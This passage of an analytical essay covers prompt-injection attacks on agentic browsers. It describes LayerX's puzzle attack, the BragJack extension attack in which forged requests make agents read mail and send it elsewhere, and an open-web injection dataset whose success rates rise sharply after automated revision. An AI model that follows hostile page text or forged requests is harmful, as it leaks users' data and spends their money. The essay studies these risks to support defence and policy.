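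That makes LayerX's result hard to compare with the vendors' rates. When LayerX reported the attack to Anthropic on 26 January 2026, Anthropic's latest published rate for the browser was 1.4%. But the puzzle was a new idea, and new attacks succeeded far more often than that against Anthropic's safeguards of the period, so LayerX's success isn't very surprising.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem, but LayerX says the patch failed. Anthropic added the action classifier to the browser later, in August. The classifier might well stop this attack, since copying credentials from a code repository has little to do with solving a puzzle. But asking an agent to win a game is a vague request, and the Claude Code classifier did badly on vague requests.

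### Orders that arrive as if from the user

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on agentic browsers that bypass the safeguards against hostile web pages. The targeted browsers accept commands for the agent from certain trusted components, such as the vendor's own web app. Weizman showed that a malicious browser extension could interfere with those components and send the agent complete requests of its own, which the agent treated as legitimate instructions.

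He made this work on Chrome with Gemini, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Chrome, the extension could read local files, take screenshots and potentially reach the camera and microphone. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* recounts that in Comet, the agent opened the test account's mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address. Comet had trusted several of Perplexity's own web domains, including a test domain with weaker protection. With Claude, the attack went through a marketing page that the extension trusted, according to Ankura (2026).

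BragJack is a real software flaw that can defeat the probe, the model and the action classifier at once, because none of them is designed to check whether a request came from the user.

The attacker has to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, so merely visiting a page doesn't expose someone to this attack. But criminals already get malicious extensions installed on a large scale. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov traced 30 Chrome extensions posing as AI assistants to a single operation. They had more than 260,000 users, and Google's store had featured several of them. Microsoft also observed agentic browsers downloading malicious extensions of this kind without asking the user for explicit approval.

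Even without an agent, the malicious extensions Zargarov studied could send the text of whatever page the user was viewing to a remote server. A hijacked agent can do more harm because it can also open the user's mailbox, read files on the computer and send messages. So far, the hijacking has only been demonstrated. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) reports that Weizman knew of no real attacks that used the technique.

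### What the vendors fixed

The responses to these three sets of findings varied widely:

| Product | Response to Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Response to LayerX | Response to BragJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Declined the report | Fixed, according to LayerX | – |
| Comet | No reply, or declined | Closed the report without acting | Paid $7,000 |
| Claude in Chrome | No reply | Attempted a fix that failed | No fixed version named |
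| Chrome with Gemini | Acknowledged | – | Fixed in Chrome 143, paid $7,000 |
| Edge with Copilot | Acknowledged | – | Fixed in Edge 150 |
| Opera Neon | – | – | No fixed version named |

The entry for Comet in the first column reflects conflicting accounts. According to the paper, Perplexity hadn't replied, but the university says the company declined the report. The table omits the three smaller browsers in LayerX's test because their makers never responded. Ankura writes that the vendors patched the BragJack flaws, while Xakep and Clubic name fixes only for Chrome and Edge. Weizman received a total of $20,500 for five vulnerabilities.

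Chrome's flaw is the clearest case of a repair that worked as it should. Weizman reported it to Google in November 2025, while working as a researcher at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Google released the fix in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published its account and eight months before BragJack became public in September.

Vendors can fix a flaw like that by releasing a new version, and anyone can check which version they have. They can't do the same for an agent that acts as if it is playing a game or reads frames it shouldn't trust. Retraining may block one puzzle but not a slightly different one. Removing the agent's access to frames would be a more reliable fix, but users may want summaries that include them. This may partly explain why the Washington findings led to acknowledgements but no announced changes, although Roesner described the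 talks with Google, Microsoft and Brave as "really good exchanges".

OpenAI's fix for Atlas is an exception, if it held up against variations on the puzzle. LayerX doesn't say whether it tried any.

### Injections on the open web

The researchers above attacked test accounts. The best evidence about real attacks comes from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), for which Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. Several team members work at Perplexity, so the agent was presumably Comet.

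The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched any of 25 suspicious text patterns, which brought the total to 1.15 million. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge twice whether each page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that got at least four of the six votes. They then replaced private details on these pages with invented ones, left the injections unchanged, and discarded pages that failed further checks, which left 32,187.

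So the web that agents already browse contains hostile instructions. We can't tell how common they are, because Chen and colleagues don't say how many pages the agent read in total. They found 13,500 distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 and between 3,700 and 7,500 in each period of 2026, but these counts don't show a trend because they depend on which pages the agent visited and which ones the researchers sampled and kept.

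The dates are more useful for tracking variety. Chen and colleagues classified each injection by its type of attack, its position on the page and its goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025, and another 133 appeared during 2026. A test that a vendor finalized at the end of 2025 would have contained none of those 133.

Most of these injections look unsophisticated. Across the whole benchmark, which includes 6,488 examples from an older one, about 96% contain an undisguised demand. Some 43% are aimed at an action the user didn't authorise, 34% at disrupting the task and 18% at extracting data. More than a third of those from real websites were in news and blog articles. Only 2% were in email, and 69 of the 32,187 were on checkout pages, where an agent could spend the user's money. The labels are based on the content of the text, not on who wrote it, so some injections may be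 pranks or experiments.

When the researchers replayed the original injections against seven models in a closed test environment, between 0.49% and 4.00% succeeded. They then let an automated attacker revise each one after every failure, with up to 64 attempts per task:

| Model | Success as found | Success after revision | Success after revision, where the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
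| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The "as found" column is roughly what we would expect from the vendors' laboratory figures. Fixed attacks seldom succeed against strong models, and these models didn't have the vendors' probes or action classifiers. The jump after revision matches what other researchers found about adaptive attackers. The last column matters most for an agent that acts with the user's authority, because many of the other successes only changed what the model told the user. A false answer can still do harm, but it doesn't let the attacker take actions such as sending email from the user's account.

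The newest models did worse in a second test in the same work. Chen and colleagues asked models to do a task on each poisoned page and, separately, to judge whether the page contained an injection. Opus 5.5 recognised the injection but still followed it on 15.83% of pages, and Sonnet 5 did so on 19.74%, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5's rate in the first test was only 2.05%, probably because that test required the attacker's specific goal, while in the second another model judged whether the response "followed" the injection in any way. Even so, the results show that a model can detect hostile text and still be influenced by it.

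### Why there are so few known victims

None of these researchers describes a user who lost money or data because a web page hijacked an agentic browser. Defenders of release can take this as a sign that the safeguards work. Chen and colleagues' results give this view some support. The injections their agent encountered seldom succeed even against models without other safeguards, and in a further test, a detector they trained blocked about 95% of the pages with the original injections.

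But the same results also fit the view that serious attackers haven't yet targeted agents. If an automated program can raise the injections' success rate against GPT-5.5 from under 1% to 65%, the people who wrote the original injections evidently weren't trying very hard, or weren't trying against that model. The scarcity of injections in email and on checkout pages also suggests this, though emails reach the agent only when a user asks it to read the mailbox. Criminals also have easier options, such as the fake AI extensions that gave one operation access to the browsing of more than 260,000 people without having to manipulate a model. On this reading, serious attacks could begin once enough people let agents handle money and correspondence.

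A third possibility is that hijacks have happened and nobody noticed. When Chen and colleagues tested their detector, they recorded 194 successful attacks that changed something in the user's account or files. In 182 of them, the agent also finished the user's task. A user who gets the requested summary has no obvious reason to look through the sent mail. Because the agent acts through the user's own session, its actions may also look normal to the mail service or shop.

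Vendors could miss the same attacks. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded while the detector was running, 848 came from pages it had passed as clean. A program had revised these attacks to get past that defence, so the proportion would be lower for ordinary attacks. Even so, any record compiled from a vendor's alarms, including most of *BrowseSafe++*, is least likely to contain the attacks that succeeded and may have hurt someone.

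The available evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, and more than one may be. The second seems to have the most direct support, because the injections found so far are crude and become much more effective with a little revision. The third is the hardest to rule out, since it predicts the same lack of reports as the first.

Public incident monitoring doesn't help much yet. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, relies on a news article and lists a laboratory demonstration under incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated summary also credits the technique jointly to LayerX and the University of Washington, which worked separately. A count of such entries would mostly measure how much press coverage researchers get.

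A vendor could learn more by auditing random sessions than by waiting for an alarm. Reviewers would compare what the agent did with what the user had asked, and trace any unexplained action back to the text the agent had read. If they checked 300,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no hijack, the true rate would very probably be below one in 100,000, provided they could recognise a hijack. They would have to ask the user about cases like a false supplier address, which looks correct.

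The audit would also have to count failed attempts, because a lack of successful attacks would be evidence for the safeguards only if skilled attackers had made many attempts. For each confirmed hijack, the vendor would need to publish the product version, the approval setting, which layers raised an alarm, what the user lost and how long the fix took. When researchers discover a new kind of attack, the vendor could search its records for earlier uses of it.

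Such audits intrude on privacy because someone has to keep and read records of people's browsing, including their mail. It would be less intrusive for agents to identify themselves to the sites they use. A bank or mail provider could then check whether an agent made a disputed payment or sent a disputed message, and report how many such cases it had found without handing over anyone's history. Vendors may resist identifying their agents. Staufer and colleagues note that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

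## How low a remaining risk would be low enough

Even with a complete record of hijacked sessions, a vendor would still have to decide how many are acceptable. Anthropic hasn't named an attack success rate it considers low enough for release, and most of its critics haven't either. Both sides still judge the product by some standard, and three recur in their arguments.

### Three standards

A strict standard is that no known attack gets through the safeguards. In August 2025, Willison went further and asked for complete protection. A more workable version comes from ordinary software, where browser makers assume their code has undiscovered bugs but try to fix the serious ones they know about. On Anthropic's own tests, Claude in Chrome would fail this version with Fable 5, because Anthropic knows of attacks that succeed and is still "working to mitigate them". It would pass with Opus 5, although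 chance could explain the difference between the two models. The standard also rewards vendors for testing less, because they will then know of fewer successful attacks.

A second standard is that the expected benefit should exceed the expected harm. OpenAI reasons this way when it describes the agent's power and its exposure to attack as a tradeoff. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, applies the same test but thinks it reasonable to be sceptical "that the tradeoff makes sense for everyday users right now", at least until agents have clearer boundaries (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

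The third standard is that the agent should do no worse than a careful person at the same task. OpenAI says it wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". The standard is appealing because people already delegate work to human assistants who sometimes fall for scams. But applying it requires knowing how often careful people fail at the same tasks.

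### From a percentage to a number of victims

An invented example shows how the second standard works. Suppose 1 million people each give their agent 20 tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 exposes the agent to a hostile page. That makes 20 million tasks and 2,000 exposures a month. If each task is worth 50 cents to the user, the total benefit is $10 million a month. The table applies three of Anthropic's published rates, which came from different tests.

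| Attack success rate | Hijacks a month | Users hijacked in a year, if never the same one twice | Average loss per hijack that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (August 2025) | 224 | 1 in 370 | $45,000 |
| 1.4% (November 2025) | 28 | 1 in 3,000 | $360,000 |
| 0.3% (August 2026, Fable 5) | 6 | 1 in 14,000 | $1.7 million |

With these inputs, even the 11.2% rate that Willison called catastrophic is easily low enough, since the average hijack would have to cost about $45,000 to cancel the benefit, and few would cost that much. But this result depends on the invented figure for how often a task involves a hostile page. If one task in 100 did, an average loss of about $450 per hijack would cancel the benefit at 11.2%, and about $17,000 would cancel it at 0.3%.

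The attack success rates are uncertain too. Newer attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the November 2025 model and safeguards, which would mean 334 hijacks a month instead of 28. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in testing, but even on favourable assumptions, that result is compatible with up to about five hijacks a month.

### What the average hides

The example also holds the number of hostile pages fixed, but attackers respond to incentives. Cutting their success rate from 1.4% to 0.3% prevents almost four-fifths of hijacks, but they could cancel that gain by planting about five times as many pages. They might do so if more people let agents handle money. A lower success rate also makes each page less profitable, so better safeguards could instead lead attackers to plant fewer.

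The estimate of six hijacks a month also assumes that they are spread evenly over time, but one working attack can reach many agents running the same version at once. Suppose an attacker hides such an attack in a review on a popular shop, and for a single day one task in 1,000 reads it. About 670 agents would meet the attack. If it worked on half of them, roughly the rate in Dziemian and colleagues' re-runs of identical scenarios, it would cause some 330 hijacks that day, more than four years' worth at six a month. If it worked on only 5% of strangers' agents, the day's total would still be more than five months' worth.

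Hijacks also differ in how much harm they do. Six hijacks could mean six stray clicks, or five stray clicks and an emptied savings account. Anthropic rated the successful attacks on Fable 5 as low severity, which is reassuring, but the rating doesn't describe the attacks. A rate that weighted each success by the damage it could do would be more useful than a plain count.

### Is it like phishing?

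Vendors compare prompt injection to the scams and phishing that people already live with. Testing that comparison would require knowing how often people fall for phishing, and OpenAI gives no figure. A click rate from a company's phishing exercise wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic's browser test counts completed harmful actions, and someone who clicks a link usually still has to type a password or approve a payment before losing anything.

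A fair comparison of agents with careful people would give both groups the same mailboxes, hostile messages and tasks, then count the harmful actions each group completed. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers doesn't provide this comparison because it measured how well people supervise an agent, not how well they do the work themselves.

Agents and people would probably fail on different messages. Hidden text can hijack an agent but has no effect on a person, though other tricks work on both. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a case that required no prompt injection. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website, fraudsters set up copies of it, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers.

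Speed and scale also weaken the comparison. A person who receives a strange invoice may put it aside or ask a colleague, while an agent can pay it within seconds when nobody is watching. An email that fools one employee may not fool the next, but it tends to fool every identical copy of an agent. A vendor can also fix all the copies at once.

The comparison is weakest on what happens to the victim afterwards. RUSI gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. One of the two ways to recover the money under UK rules covers payments the customer didn't consent to, but the bank can argue that the owner consented by giving the agent the job.

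The other, in force since October 2024, makes payment firms reimburse people whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000, according to Freshfields (2026). But the rules define such a scam as one that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and they don't make clear what happens when the fraudster deceives software. The owner may therefore get nothing because the invoice fooled the agent, even though the firms would probably have had to refund the money if it had fooled the owner in person.

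### Who bears the loss

American law has a similar gap. As the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains, federal law limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, or $500 if they report it within 60 days. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer. But the customer may lose this protection if they give a card or login to someone who then uses it beyond what the customer allowed. The association, which represents retail banks, leaves open whether that exception covers an agent that an attacker has compromised.

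Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats liability between customer and bank as largely settled in the bank's favour, because anyone who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what follows. However, its example is an agent that misjudges what its user wants and books a flight with an impossibly short connection, not one under an attacker's control. An agentic browser may also act in a session that the user opened, without receiving the password, so it isn't obvious that the user has handed over any credentials.

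Goodwin notes that credit card holders can dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and that in practice the merchant bears the loss. A hijacked agent that buys something by credit card may therefore do less lasting damage to its user than one that makes a bank transfer.

In autumn 2026 several large US financial companies took steps to avoid bearing the risk of customers' AI agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab refused to let outside agents act in customers' accounts. Wells Fargo allowed them at the customer's risk. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November make customers responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions, and require them to keep proof if they withdraw its permission. TechRadar's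 *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's new terms also hold customers responsible if their agent is hacked. A bank would presumably count prompt injection as hacking.

Contracts may not settle who pays, though. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can't use an agreement to impose more liability for unauthorised transfers than federal rules permit. If a court decided that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, that limit would apply despite the bank's new terms.

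The banks' restrictions are weak evidence about how dangerous agents are, because banks also worry that agents will move customers' savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to ones paying 3.3% to 5%. That could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate reported in National Law Review. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the October reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

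UK authorities have mostly asked questions so far. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether payments by agents need new rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). The competition regulator confirmed the same month that existing consumer law applies to AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. In July the UK government asked whether the rules on consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, in a consultation that closed on 6 October. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that month that a principal is typically responsible for an agent that stays within its remit, in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons. This leaves open whether an agent obeying an attacker is still within its remit.

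Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for purchases and messages, and Goodwin says the law doesn't settle disputes between users and the companies that provide agents. This matters for the second standard because a vendor that doesn't pay for hijacks can ignore most of the harm they cause when it decides whether to release a product. It may then accept more risk than its customers would have.

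Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) warns that if users bear every loss from a technically permitted payment, they will find agents hard to trust, but if providers bear the cost of every unexpected result, useful products may become uneconomic.

A vendor could partly solve this by promising to refund hijack losses. Suppose the average loss in the earlier example is $2,000. Six hijacks a month would cost the vendor $12,000, or just over one cent per user, while 334 would cost 67 cents per user. A vendor that believed its own low rate could afford the promise, although one bad day could cost as much as several years of refunds. Some customers would also blame a hijack for purchases they merely regretted, and a refund would not undo the leak of a confidential email.

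### The same rate in three settings

A company can reduce its exposure by limiting the agent to approved domains. If this removes 95% of the exposures in the example, a 1.4% rate means one or two hijacks a month, fewer than a 0.3% rate produces on the open web. The restriction also leaves an attacker fewer places to send data. Some risk remains, because a supplier's message in an approved portal can still contain an injection.

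The company can also better weigh the remaining risk, since it can keep logs, exclude payments and decide which tasks justify the risk. It may need to exclude payments because American law protects businesses less than consumers. Goodwin explains that a payment nobody authorised still generally binds the business if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Anthropic considers the risk too high for some data, even with tight limits. If an organisation has enabled its settings for US health-privacy law, Claude in Chrome is off by default. An organisation that turns it on must also choose which sites Claude may open, and Anthropic still recommends against using it on pages with regulated data.

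Release is hardest to justify for a consumer who is logged in to both email and a bank. An injection in one message could give an attacker access to the person's savings, and the bank may refuse a refund. The average benefit across all users might still exceed the average harm, but that would not compensate someone who lost their savings. Anthropic suggests using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. That helps, but access to email is dangerous by itself because other services send password resets there.

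Many consumers seem to be cautious already. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports research in which only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

An attacker can gain much less if the task needs no login. A hijacked agent comparing hotels while logged out might return a false answer or waste the user's time, so even 224 hijacks a month among a million people could be tolerable. It would make little sense to demand that nobody know a way past the safeguards. The user can still lose money by acting on a false answer, such as by paying a fake shop the agent recommended, but they have a chance to check it first.

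### What more data could settle

Better data could resolve much of the disagreement about expected harm. Vendors could measure how often agents meet hostile pages, how often attacks succeed on accounts the attacker has never seen, and what victims lose. Comparing agents with careful people on the same tasks would show whether agents do worse. If hijacks proved rare and the losses small, critics such as Eriksen would have less reason to doubt the tradeoff, though he also wants clearer limits on what agents may do.

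More data would do less to settle the other disagreements. Someone who requires that there be no known way past the safeguards could change their verdict after a single new attack. A year with few incidents won't do much to reassure someone who fears one large attack more than many small ones.

Some of the disagreement is about fairness, which measurement can't settle. In the example, each user gains $10 a month while a few may suffer serious losses. Some people may accept that exchange because the total benefit is larger, while others may reject it unless the victims get their money back or every user understood the risk before turning the agent on. People who email those users also bear some of the risk without having agreed to it, because a hijacked agent can leak their messages.
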